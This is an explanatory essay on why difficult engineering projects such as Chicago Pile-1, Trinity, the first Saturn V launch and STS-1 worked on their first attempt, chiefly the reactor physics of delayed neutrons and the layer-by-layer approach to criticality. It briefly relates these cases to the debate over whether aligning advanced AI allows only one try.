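# First-attempt successes in engineering: how theory, partial tests and margins secured them, and whether advanced AI can be built the same way

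## What counts as a first attempt, and as success

In engineering, a first attempt is the first operation of a complete system under the conditions its makers built it for, even if they tested its parts beforehand. Some very difficult machines have worked on their first attempt. The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, the day after its builders laid the last bricks. The first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. The Saturn V, the rocket that later took astronauts to the Moon, flew successfully on its first launch in November 1967. In April 1981 the Space Shuttle carried two astronauts to orbit and back on its first orbital flight, STS-1.

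New technologies do not usually work well on the first attempt. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) collects cases in which the first version was close to useless. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message of a few hundred characters and failed completely after three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin produced too little to save the first patient. Korzekwa argues that inventors chasing a milestone improve the few properties it depends on and neglect the others, because a design that must meet every practical demand at once is much harder to get right. The clearest exception he knows of is the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret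 and from very scarce material, so its scientists had to solve many of the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa did not check the pattern rigorously, and he estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four regularities in his essay is mostly wrong.

His pattern concerns usefulness, though, and a machine may do what its builders wanted without being useful. The first aeroplane to fly the Atlantic crash-landed in Ireland, but it had completed the crossing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* records that Chicago Pile-1 generated about half a watt, which is barely enough for a small light bulb and useless for a power station. But the physicist Enrico Fermi, who directed the work, wanted to know whether a chain reaction would sustain itself under control, and it did. How surprising such successes are depends a good deal on how one defines "first"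 and "worked".

### The whole and its parts

Roger Hildebrand, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project as an undergraduate, objected to the idea that Fermi's reactor worked straight away. He said in the University of Chicago's *How the first chain reaction changed science* that nobody should imagine Fermi's team succeeded "on the first try", because they had built and rebuilt their stacks of uranium and graphite thirty times. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) gives the same number but adds that all thirty stacks were subcritical, meaning that none could sustain a chain reaction. The team had a great deal of practice, as Hildebrand said, but the first pile they built to sustain a reaction did so.

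Each of those small piles was a partial test, meaning a trial of a component, a smaller version or a limited range of conditions that engineers run before they try the whole. The bomb had partial tests too. On 7 May 1945, the Trinity crew set off a stack of 108 tons of conventional explosive threaded with tubes of diluted plutonium, in an operation that the National Security Archive documents on film. This gave them a known blast to compare the bomb with, but it could not show whether a plutonium core would explode.

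Earlier rocket programmes also typically worked up to a complete vehicle, using a long series of launches to verify each element of a new design, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Apollo 4 The First Flight of the Saturn V*. On Apollo 4, the first Saturn V launch, NASA instead tested all three stages at once, which NASA's *55 Years Ago* calls an all-up test.

An attempt can also be more or less of a first. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about projects that allow only one try, proposed that an attempt is more of a first the less it resembles all the previous attempts put together. On that view, Chicago Pile-1 was less of a first than Trinity, because it came at the end of a graded series, while nobody had set off a nuclear explosion of any size before Trinity.

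### Three standards of success

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise that helps show what "worked" can cover. The workshop leader rolls a metal ball down a toy-car ramp and off the edge. Participants must say where on the floor to put a cup so that the ball lands in it. They may measure anything they like and ask for partial runs, but they get only one full run from the top of the ramp to the floor.

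The physics is short. A ball that leaves the ramp horizontally at speed *v*, from a height *h* above the floor, lands at a distance

*d* = *v* √(2*h*/*g*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Height is easy to measure, so nearly all the difficulty lies in *v*. A participant called Alison calculates it from the height of the ramp. She remembers late on that a rolling ball spends some of its energy on spinning (two sevenths of it, for a solid ball on a flat surface), corrects for that, and misses the cup altogether. She had seen the ramp flex and had decided that the flexing could not matter much.

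Robert, who goes next, gives up on deriving the speed. He has the leader roll the ball down the ramp several times, stopping it at the bottom, and reads *v* off the video frames. Just before the full run, he has a feeling that the ball will land beyond the cup, so he has the cup moved half an inch further out. The ball goes in, hits the back of the cup and knocks it over.

The ball landed in the cup, so Robert succeeded by the rules of the workshop and by the simplest standard, which is whether the design worked. A second standard is whether it worked as predicted, meaning that the quantities the builders committed to beforehand came out as stated. Robert fails this one, because he chose the cup's final position on a hunch and did not predict that the cup would fall over. The third standard is whether it worked with margin, which is the distance between what the design can tolerate and what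 the theory predicts it will meet. A wide cup with a heavy base would have had plenty of margin, but Robert's could not stay upright when the ball hit it.

An attempt can meet the third standard without meeting the second, because a generous margin can make it succeed even when the prediction was wrong, as happened on STS-1. At ignition, a pressure wave from the booster rockets pushed the body flap, a hinged panel under the main engines, well past the point at which its hydraulics should have been damaged. The flap turned out to be tougher than its design specified, as FOX 9's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight* recounts, and nobody knew at the time that anything had happened. NASA lists the major systems as tested successfully, but also lists sixteen heat-protection tiles lost and 148 damaged. The flight worked, but not as predicted, and some of the margin that saved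 it was strength the engineers had not counted on.

The predictions for Chicago Pile-1 were much more accurate. Days before the pile was finished, Fermi used measurements taken during construction to predict, almost to the brick, how large it had to be for the reaction to become self-sustaining. Trinity falls somewhere between the two. The bomb exploded with a force of about 20 kilotons of TNT, but the scientists' estimates of its yield had varied widely, and Korzekwa notes that some expected it to fail entirely.

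NASA learned rather little from Apollo 4's success about how much margin the Saturn V design had. The flight looks excellent on the evidence from that day, but the second Saturn V flight, Apollo 6, ran into significant problems five months later, according to collectSPACE.

### One try, or the first of several

A single-try attempt is one whose failure would prevent another. People often confuse this with a first attempt, but the two are independent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, gives useful examples of both in his essay on irretrievability. Viking 1 had been working on the surface of Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers on Earth sent it new battery software. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive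 instructions, including any that might have repaired the mistake. The engineers could not try again, even though nothing about the lander was a first by then.

Whether an attempt is single-try also depends on whose attempt it is. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky writes that the mission was the only try for a scientist who had staked part of a career on it, but not for humanity. Being able to retry parts of a project also doesn't make the whole project repeatable. In his example, a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders ordinarily get one chance at the company.

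A shortage of time can look like having only one attempt. A reader of the essay illustrated the difference with two ways of dealing with an asteroid on course for Earth. If interceptors can reach it early, there is a deadline, but a first miss may leave time for another launch. If the defense is a shield close to Earth, nobody can find out how well it works until the asteroid arrives.

None of the four main historical cases was a single-try attempt for the institution behind it.

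| Case | Date | What was new | What a failure would have cost | Second try possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | 2 December 1942 | A self-sustaining chain reaction | If it never started, time in a wartime race; if it ran away, contamination in a large city | Yes, with a larger pile or with the air pumped out of the same one |
| Trinity | 16 July 1945 | A nuclear explosion, by implosion of a plutonium core | About half the world's plutonium, perhaps scattered over the desert | Yes, with plutonium still to come from the production reactors |
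| Saturn V (Apollo 4) | 9 November 1967 | All three stages flying together | The rocket, an uncrewed spacecraft and months of the Moon programme | Yes; NASA launched 13 in all |
| STS-1 | 12 April 1981 | A crew on the first orbital flight of a new spacecraft | Two astronauts and the orbiter Columbia | Yes for NASA, with a later orbiter; not for the crew |

A runaway reaction would have been far worse than a pile that failed to start. Failure to start would have meant embarrassment and delay, and the builders had already prepared for it by hanging a balloon-cloth envelope around the pile so that they could remove the air, which absorbs neutrons. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, learned late that the pile was being built under a university stadium. He and a committee of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that it posed little danger, according to Atomic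 Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, says that some unknown effect that strengthened the reaction as it grew could have left part of Chicago uninhabitable.

The worry at Trinity was losing plutonium. According to the National Park Service's *The Concrete Bowl*, half of the world's supply was at stake. Scientists spent months on ways to recover it from a failed explosion, including a 214-ton steel vessel. They dropped these schemes in March 1945, partly because plutonium production was running ahead of expectations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Testing the Bomb* reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, concluded there would be enough for a second test.

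STS-1 directly put lives at risk. It was the first crewed orbital test flight of a spacecraft that had never flown uncrewed, according to the spaceflight site Space Odyssey Hub.

In every case the institution would have survived a failed first attempt. The Manhattan Project had a second bomb design, a uranium gun that its scientists trusted enough to use without a test. NASA had survived the fire that killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, and it later lost two Shuttle crews without closing down. The Shuttle fleet retired in 2011, according to FOX 10 Phoenix. The later Shuttle losses are weaker evidence, since a programme with a record can survive a loss that might have ended it on its first flight. A disaster on STS-1 could well have ended the Shuttle, but it would hardly have ended NASA or the country's ability to build another spacecraft.

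### What held the attempts up

These cases relied, in quite different proportions, on theory, partial tests, margin, and some means of stopping or escape. Chicago Pile-1 had no radiation shielding or cooling system, but it had Fermi's calculations, measurements from thirty smaller piles, and several independent ways to shut down the reaction, including a man with an axe ready to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod. Nobody can halt a bomb once it has fired, so the Trinity planners relied on distance and looked for a site remote enough that people could leave. Apollo 4 carried no crew. The STS-1 astronauts could eject, and John Young, the commander, later said they would have done so if they had known about the flap.

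These supports improve the odds but do not guarantee success. NASA lost Mars Observer even though the physics was thoroughly understood and experienced engineers had spent years preparing. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that tests on Earth would not have faithfully reproduced those conditions.

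AI is the reason for Yudkowsky's interest in space probes and for much of the recent interest in the first reactor. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky holds that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* attributes Fermi's success to an understanding that nobody yet has of AI. Others, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, expect developers to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and survivable failures, much as Fermi's team did from the small piles.

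## Knowing what governs the outcome: delayed neutrons and Chicago Pile-1

To run Chicago Pile-1 safely, the physicists most needed to understand how fast a chain reaction grows. A person moving a rod by hand can stop a reaction that takes minutes to double, but is very unlikely to stop one that doubles every second. Roughly one in a hundred of the neutrons in the pile determined which kind of reaction they would face.

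### Fission, the moderator and k

When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts of energy and two or three new neutrons. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a declassified wartime report on the pile, Fermi (1952) assumed an average of 2.2 neutrons per fission. A chain reaction occurs when the new neutrons split more nuclei, releasing neutrons that split still more.

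Most neutrons never cause another fission. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Impurities absorb other neutrons, and some escape through the surface. Fission happens mainly in the rare isotope uranium-235, which slow neutrons split far more readily than fast ones do. Snell (1985), who worked in Chicago's cyclotron group, recalls measurements showing that a chain reaction of fast neutrons in uranium metal would need more than twelve times the natural proportion of uranium-235. The builders therefore needed a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons through repeated collisions while absorbing few of them. They chose graphite because it was the only suitable material they could get in sufficient quantity and purity.

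The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If 1,000 neutrons in one generation lead to 1,000 in the next, *k* is 1 and the reactor is critical. If they lead to 990, the reaction dies away, and if they lead to 1,010, it grows by 1% per generation.

Neutrons leak through the surface of a real pile, so its *k* is lower than that of an endless lattice of the same uranium and graphite. Fermi calculated that the finished pile's materials would have had an average *k* of about 1.054 in an endless lattice. Leakage lowered this to an effective *k* of only about 1.0006 in the actual pile with every neutron absorber removed. Switching from one brand of graphite to a purer one raised *k* by 0.007, over ten times the pile's excess above 1.

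### If every neutron were prompt

Nearly all fission neutrons are prompt, meaning that they appear practically at the moment of fission. In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to slow down, drift through the graphite and cause the next fission. Call this time *ℓ*. If there were no other neutrons, the power would grow exponentially, with a reactor period (the time in which it grows by a factor of e, about 2.72) of

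*T* = *ℓ* / (*k* − 1).

At *k* = 1.0006 this gives 0.001/0.0006, or about 1.7 seconds. A pile running at half a watt would exceed 30 megawatts half a minute later if nothing stopped the rise.

The control rods would have been dangerously slow at that rate. According to Fermi's report, the safety rods took about 2 seconds to go in and the motor-driven regulating rod took 20. With a period of 1.7 seconds, the power would triple in 2 seconds and grow about 160,000-fold in 20, ignoring the neutrons the rods absorbed on the way in. A safety rod that dropped promptly might still have saved the pile. But holding the power steady by hand would have been close to impossible, because a small error in the rod's position would have changed the power greatly before anyone could correct it.

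### Neutrons that arrive late

Physicists found the way out of this difficulty in 1939, almost incidentally. Niels Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery of fission at a conference in Washington on 26 January. Richard Roberts and R. C. Meyer were among the researchers at the city's Carnegie Institution who then took up the subject, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). With P. Wang, they soon reported that uranium kept emitting neutrons for a while after they stopped bombarding it. Szilard and Zinn (1939) cited their paper by mid-March.

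These delayed neutrons come from some of the fragments left by fission. Such a fragment emits a neutron only after undergoing a radioactive decay, which can take from a fraction of a second to a minute or more. The delay depends on the fragment, and nothing about the pile can shorten it.

It is less clear who first realised what this meant for control. *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) raised the general problem in May, including the danger that a mass of concentrated uranium might explode. But by spring 1942, the Chicago laboratory was measuring delayed neutrons because it expected to depend on them.

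*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, takes its description of the experiment from a report by Snell, Nedzel and Ibser dated 15 May 1942. They put 106 pounds of uranium oxide around a neutron counter, beside the target of the university's cyclotron. Neutrons from the cyclotron split some of the uranium. One operator then switched the cyclotron off while another began photographing the counter's dials next to a stopwatch, usually getting the first picture within half a second. Apart from a small background, the neutrons counted after the switch-off were delayed neutrons.

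The team made about forty runs. Bombardments of a second or two brought out the shortest delays, and bombardments of 15 to 20 minutes built up the fragments with the longest delays. After a strong bombardment, the team could follow the fading signal for about 13 minutes. Its decay fitted a mixture of four groups of fragments, with half-lives of about 2.5, 7, 24 and 57 seconds. The team found that 1.0 ± 0.2% of fission neutrons came at least a hundredth of a second late, and about 0.07% came as much as a minute late.

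So the Chicago group knew the size and timing of the effect more than six months before the pile ran. They had measured it with too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The result also held for a full-sized pile because the delayed fraction is a property of fission, and a nucleus splits the same way beside a cyclotron as inside 400 tons of graphite.

### The calculation at k = 1.0006

Physicists kept measuring delayed neutrons after the war. *Delayed Neutrons from Fissionable Isotopes of Uranium, Plutonium, and Thorium* (Keepin, Wimett and Zeigler, 1957) reports measurements made at Los Alamos. Textbooks now usually give uranium-235 a delayed fraction *β* of about 0.0065 and a mean delay *τ* of about 13 seconds.

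With these values, prompt neutrons make up 0.9935 of each generation. On their own they would multiply by 1.0006 × 0.9935, which is 0.9941, so a burst of prompt neutrons shrinks by about 0.6% per generation and eventually dies out. Before it does, each neutron that starts a burst leads to about 169 neutrons in total, counting itself. The fissions they cause go on to yield about 1.10 delayed neutrons, which appear 13 seconds later on average and start new bursts. The whole reaction can therefore grow by only about 10% every 13 seconds, however quickly the prompt neutrons come and go in between. In symbols,

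*T* ≈ *τ* × (*β* − (*k* − 1)) / (*k* − 1) = 13 × 0.0059 / 0.0006 ≈ 128 seconds.

The period is now slightly more than two minutes instead of 1.7 seconds, so the power would rise by about 17% in the 20 seconds that the regulating rod needed.

The recorded rise agrees fairly well with the calculation, though the records are somewhat inconsistent. Fermi writes that with all the cadmium out, the intensity grew by "a factor of 2 every minute", which corresponds to a period of 87 seconds. Later on the same page, he gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. If he meant the period, that is 120 seconds, very close to the calculated value. The Smyth Report takes this term to mean the doubling time, which would make the period 173 seconds. The calculated period falls between the lowest and highest of these values.

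The match may be partly circular, because Fermi states the figure of 1.0006 without deriving it and may have inferred it from the rate of rise. The figure may also be too high for the run on 2 December. The U.S. Department of Energy gives 1.0006 as the value reached that day, but Fermi gives it for the pile with all the cadmium removed, and the last pull that day moved the rod only one foot. For one of the control strips, he found a relaxation time of about four hours at one centimetre beyond the critical position, and the time was inversely proportional to the distance. At one foot, it would be about eight minutes. If the last rod behaved like this strip, power rose more slowly in the pile's first run than 1.0006 implies.

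Based on the 1942 measurements, the group would have expected a slower rise than the one they got. The four measured half-lives and their relative intensities give a mean delay of about 17.6 seconds. With that delay and a delayed fraction of 0.010, the same formula predicts a period of about four and a half minutes at *k* = 1.0006, or a doubling in about three. This fits the recollection of Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago project, in a passage of his memoir quoted in University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*. He says that by Fermi's calculations, which he had checked himself, the power would take "some minutes" to double. The recorded rise with the cadmium out was probably two or three times faster than the 1942 constants imply, but it was still slow enough to control easily.

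Running the pile was almost dull. The operators pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the power to reach the level they wanted, and pushed the strip back to about the critical position. They then moved it a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to compensate for changes in air pressure. With the strip one centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was four hours. Without delayed neutrons it would have been about three minutes, and ordinary changes in the weather could have set the power climbing. Volney Wilson's group had built an automatic circuit to hold the power steady, but they reported in an appendix to Fermi's report that it was little used because regulating by hand was so easy.

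### Where control ends

Delayed neutrons limit how fast the reaction grows only as long as prompt neutrons cannot sustain it by themselves. Prompt neutrons multiply by *k* × (1 − *β*) in each generation, and this product reaches 1 when *k* is about 1.0065. At that point, which reactor physicists call prompt critical, bursts of prompt neutrons no longer die out, and the reaction can continue without the delayed neutrons.

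| *k* | Period if all neutrons were prompt | Period with delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 1.7 seconds | about 130 seconds |
| 1.002 | 0.5 seconds | about 30 seconds |
| 1.004 | 0.25 seconds | about 9 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 0.15 seconds | about 1.5 seconds |
| 1.01 | 0.1 seconds | about 0.3 seconds |

These figures come from a fuller version of the formula that includes the prompt lifetime. It uses a single mean delay for all delayed neutrons, which overstates the periods once *k* is well above 1. With the real mixture of delays, the period at *k* = 1.0065 is closer to one second.

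*Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified report, distinguishes in the same way between reactors that depend partly on delayed neutrons, which double their power in minutes or perhaps seconds, and reactions that prompt neutrons can sustain alone, which double in a small fraction of a second and are explosive in character. A graphite pile beyond the limit would still have been far slower than a bomb, in which each generation of fast neutrons takes only a tiny fraction of a thousandth of a second. But it could have overheated and wrecked itself before anyone on the balcony reacted. Modern power reactors stay below the same limit, and according to *Effect of Delayed Neutrons on Reactor Control* they all have safety systems to keep them there.

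Fermi's group overestimated the value of *k* at which the pile would become prompt critical. Their delayed neutron fraction of 1.0 ± 0.2% put it between 1.008 and 1.012, but the modern value is below that range. The error made the pile seem safer than it was. It did no harm because the pile, at *k* = 1.0006, was less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical, even by the modern figure.

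Later piles could come closer to the limit. The Smyth Report describes a typical operating pile with *k* at 1.01 when all its control rods are out, which is at the limit by the 1942 measurement and past it by today's. The designers also kept the effect of any one rod on *k* to 0.002, so pulling a single rod from a pile that was just critical would take it less than a third of the way to the true limit. The builders could set such rules because they knew roughly where the danger began, and the single-rod rule left enough margin to cover the error in their estimate.

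### How much of this was theory

Theory helped secure the success, but many of the facts it depended on came from experiment. Nobody had derived from first principles that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, or that some of them would be delayed. Physicists at Columbia and in Washington discovered both in 1939. Snell's team measured the delays, and the group determined *k* for different lattices using small piles.

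Theory let Fermi combine the measurements into a forecast for a machine that nobody had run. From the delayed fraction, the delays and *k*, he could calculate how quickly the power would rise. He could also estimate the value of *k* above which the rise would no longer be gentle.

The group could have learned some of this by cautious trial. Just below critical, the pile already took a long time to settle at a new level after each rod movement, so an observant operator who had never heard of delayed neutrons would have noticed that something was slowing the response. But finding the limit by trial would have been dangerous, especially in the middle of Chicago, because extrapolating from smaller values of *k* would have been misleading. Near *k* = 1, the period is roughly inversely proportional to the excess over 1, so someone who had seen a period of 130 seconds at 1.0006 might reasonably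 have expected about 12 seconds at 1.0065. The actual period at 1.0065 is closer to one second.

The builders also had doubts despite the theory. Compton wrote that there would be "ample time for adjustments" if the calculation proved correct, which suggests he thought it might not. Wilson's group attributed their elaborate controls to an "initial lack of knowledge" of how the pile would behave, and at one point they had wanted a safety rod that could go in within a second. In a later account, published as *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi says that a squad stood by to flood the pile with a neutron-absorbing solution because nobody had tried the experiment before. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, quoted by the U.S. Department of Energy, still called it a "gamble".

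The low power of the first run reduced the risk. Half a watt hardly warms 400 tons of graphite, so any unexpected effect of heat on *k* was unlikely to appear. Even ten days later the group stopped at about 200 watts, because the unshielded pile was sending radiation into the street. Wilson's group later reported that *k* seemed to depend on temperature in a stable way, but they could observe this only once the pile was running.

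Theory was weakest on the size of the pile. Fermi found afterwards that the small piles had given values of *k* that were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004. That error is five or six times the finished pile's excess over 1 and more than half the distance to prompt critical. The original plan was for a sphere 26 feet across, with about 75 layers. Leakage falls roughly with the square of the radius, so a rough calculation from Fermi's dimensions gives the full sphere a *k* of about 1.01 with all the cadmium out, which is beyond the prompt-critical limit. Cadmium would have kept such a pile under control, but anyone who trusted the design figures and withdrew all of it would have been in serious danger. The builders stopped at the 57th layer because their neutron counts showed that the pile was already big enough.

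## Measuring below the danger point: the small piles and the approach to criticality

The builders could stop at the right layer because the group had spent more than a year measuring uranium and graphite in amounts too small to sustain a reaction. They did this only partly out of caution. Henry Smyth, who wrote the Smyth Report, had little doubt that building a full pile to the best available design early in 1942 would have led to plutonium sooner than first doing small experiments and improving the calculations. But the group could not get enough material for a full pile for nearly nine months, so they built small piles instead.

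### Reading k from a pile too small to react

An exponential pile is a stack of uranium and graphite, too small to sustain a chain reaction, with a steady source of neutrons near the bottom. Neutrons spread upwards from the source, and leakage and absorption reduce their number by the same factor with each equal increase in height, which gives the pile its name. Fissions in the uranium replace some of the lost neutrons, so the number falls more slowly in a better lattice.

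Fermi worked out how to get *k* from the rate of this fall. For a pile with a square base of side *a*,

*k* = 1 + *L*² (2π²/*a*² − 1/*b*²),

where *b* is the height over which the neutron intensity falls by a factor of e. *L*, about 26 centimetres in these lattices, is a measure of how far a neutron travels between its birth and its absorption. The term with *a* in it allows for leakage through the sides, so the formula gives the *k* of an endless lattice.

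An appendix to Fermi's report has the readings for three of these piles. Pile 18 was 99 inches square and about 124 inches high. The physicists measured the neutrons with foils of indium, a metal that becomes radioactive when it absorbs them, placed at three heights along the centre line. After corrections, a foil 84 centimetres above the base gave 34,161 counts a minute, and one 126 centimetres higher gave 4,587. The count fell by a factor of about 7.4, which makes *b* about 63 centimetres. If *k* had been exactly 1, *b* would have been about 58 centimetres. The difference of 5 centimetres gave a value of 1.032 for *k*.

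An error of half a centimetre in *b* shifts *k* by about 0.003, roughly the amount by which the small piles later proved to have underestimated *k*. Before testing uranium metal at a new location, the group rebuilt an earlier pile there to check that it gave the same result. They had too little metal for a whole lattice, so they replaced four layers of oxide with metal and calculated *k* for the metal from the change in the fall-off across those layers.

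Most of the early progress came from purer materials.

| Date | Materials | *k* of an endless lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial black uranium oxide, 2 to 5% impurities | 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Black oxide, less than 1% impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether (Pile 9) | 1.007 |
| By mid-November 1942 | Purified oxide in Speer graphite (Pile 18) | 1.03 |
| By mid-November 1942 | Purified oxide in purer AGOT graphite (Pile 27) | 1.04 |
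| By mid-November 1942 | Uranium metal in the best AGOT graphite (Pile 29) | 1.07 |

These are the Smyth Report's figures, and the last three are for the lattices that made up most of the full pile. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* gives 1.004 for July and reports sixteen exponential piles between 15 September and 15 November alone. In 1941 nobody was sure that *k* would ever exceed 1. By 1 July 1942, before any pile had given a value above 1, Compton was predicting 1.04 to 1.05 for purified oxide and graphite with the air removed.

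### Counting down to the 56th layer

The exponential piles showed that a large enough pile would sustain a chain reaction, but they could not show exactly how large it had to be. Fermi determined that from measurements on the full-scale pile as it grew.

Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so the pile needed no other source. Each night the crew left an indium foil as near the centre as possible, and in the morning they measured its activity, *A*. As a pile approaches critical size, *A* increases without limit, which makes it awkward to extrapolate. Fermi therefore plotted *R*²/*A*, where *R* is the pile's radius, because it falls to zero at the critical size. In a sphere of material with a *k* of exactly 1, *A* is proportional to *R*², so *R*²/*A* stays constant as the sphere grows. If *k* is above 1, *A* rises faster than *R*², so *R*²/*A* falls. The unfinished pile was a sphere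 with its top missing, so Fermi estimated an equivalent radius for each stage.

The first four columns below are from Fermi's report. The last column is an illustration, not his forecast, and shows where a straight line through the *R*²/*A* values in that row and the row above would reach zero.

| Layers built | *A* (counts a minute) | *R* (cm) | *R*²/*A* | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
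| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 | 55.8 |
| 57 | no limit | 356 | | |

Between the 51st and 54th layers, for example, *R*²/*A* fell by 15.5, or about 5.2 per layer. At that rate, it would fall the remaining 9.5 to zero in another 1.8 layers.

Fermi drew a curve through his points, and it reached zero at about the 56th layer. According to Invention & Technology, he had already settled on that figure by 30 November, when the crew stacked the 52nd layer, and he asked for a 57th as insurance. The readings in the table show only that the pile became critical after the 54th layer and no later than the 57th. But Fermi's dimensions imply that each layer at this stage raised the pile's effective *k* by about 0.0012. With a *k* of 1.0006, the finished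 pile would then be about half a layer past critical, so the forecast was right to within about a layer.

All the straight lines in the table reach zero too early, so a builder who trusted them would have become careful sooner than necessary. This is probably because the builders put the best uranium and graphite near the centre, so later layers added less. If the best material had been on the outside, the lines might well have reached zero after the true critical layer, and the method would have been much less safe.

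The crew had a safeguard besides the forecast. Well before the critical layer, they put strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, into slots in the pile. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to see how close the pile was to critical. Without the strips, the reaction would have started by itself as soon as the pile was big enough. The Smyth Report calls the use of the strips fortunate, because the pile approached critical earlier than the designers had anticipated. Working in layers also kept the steps small. Each layer added 0.0012 to the reproduction factor, so with all the cadmium out, the pile would have needed about five layers beyond critical before prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction.

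### The run of 2 December

Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, who led the two construction crews, measured the finished pile on the evening of 1 December and were certain it would work. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the control rods and left it until morning.

The next day's procedure was much like the countdown, except that the group now raised *k* by withdrawing cadmium instead of adding layers. Below critical, a pile never goes completely quiet, because each stray neutron from the uranium starts a short chain of fissions. If stray neutrons add *S* to each generation, the number in the pile settles at

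*n* = *S* / (1 − *k*).

Suppose *S* is 100. The pile settles at 10,000 neutrons when *k* is 0.99 and at 100,000 when *k* is 0.999. It also takes longer to settle as *k* approaches 1. Fermi could therefore check each step by both the level the count reached and how quickly it got there. According to Invention & Technology, he wanted these checks because one constant in his formulas was still uncertain.

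According to the U.S. Department of Energy's account, which is based on interviews with people who were there, the group rehearsed and then withdrew all but the last rod. George Weil stood on the floor of the squash court to move that one by hand. At 10:37 Fermi told him to pull it to 13 feet. The counters sped up, and Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the pen would level off. A few minutes later it did. Weil moved the rod out another foot, then six inches, then twice more by 11:25, and each time the pen levelled off as Fermi had predicted.

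Fermi had the automatic safety rod put back in as a check, and the count dropped at once. At 11:35 the crew took it out again. The count climbed until the rod slammed back into the pile by itself. The pile was behaving normally, but someone had set the rod's trip point too low. The false alarm did show that the automatic rod worked. Fermi then sent everyone to lunch.

In the afternoon the count rose so high that the operators had to change the scales on their instruments. At 3:20 Weil pulled the rod out six inches, and the count levelled off once more. Fermi then asked him to pull it out another foot and told Compton that this time the count would keep climbing. He worked out the rate of rise several times on his slide rule and found that the count kept growing by the same factor each minute, which meant the reaction was sustaining itself.

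Accounts of the run's length vary. The Department of Energy's pamphlet has it running from 3:25 to 3:53, but notes that 3:36 is now the official starting time. Invention & Technology has it starting at 3:42 and lasting eleven minutes, which also ends it at 3:53. *Chicago Pile-1* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) gives it less than five minutes. The sources also differ on what stopped the reaction. In the interviews, Fermi called for Zinn to put in the emergency rod. In Fermi's own report, the automatic device pulled in the safety rods when the power reached about half a watt. His report is more technical and probably the better guide, but both events may have happened within moments of each other.

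### Ways of stopping the pile

The group had prepared several means of shutting the pile down:

- Weil could push his rod back in. Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to take the pile below critical.
- The automatic safety rod hung outside the pile on an electrically operated catch, with a weight ready to pull it in. Three separate neutron detectors could each cut the current and release it, so a power failure would have released it too.
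- Zinn held the rope of another weighted rod, which the group called Zip. Norman Hilberry was the man with the axe, in case the automatic rod failed.
- Three men on a platform above the pile could flood it with a solution of cadmium salt, even if every rod had jammed.

These methods could fail for different reasons. A broken circuit would not have stopped Zinn from letting go of a rope, and a jammed slot would not have stopped the liquid. But they all worked by absorbing neutrons and took time to act, so they all depended on the delayed neutrons to keep the reaction slow.

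### Why the small trials could be trusted

Small piles are a useful guide to large ones because, at low power, nothing important and new happens at full size. The same lattice has the same *k* at any size, apart from the effect of leakage, which decreases smoothly as the pile gets bigger. The Smyth Report describes how the group tested this by building piles with the same lattice in different overall sizes, to see whether each gave the same *k* for an endless pile.

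The same law holds on both sides of the threshold. Neutrons behave no differently when *k* passes 1, so measurements made below the threshold also applied above it.

The pile also gave plenty of warning that it was nearing criticality. The foil's activity at 54 layers was almost 300 times its activity at 15, and it nearly tripled over the last three of those layers. Fermi could see from his readings roughly how far he had left to go, whereas a brittle beam may look much the same at nine tenths of its breaking load as at half. The readings also showed, while the sphere was still unfinished, that *k* was higher than the exponential piles had indicated.

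### The objection to a city site

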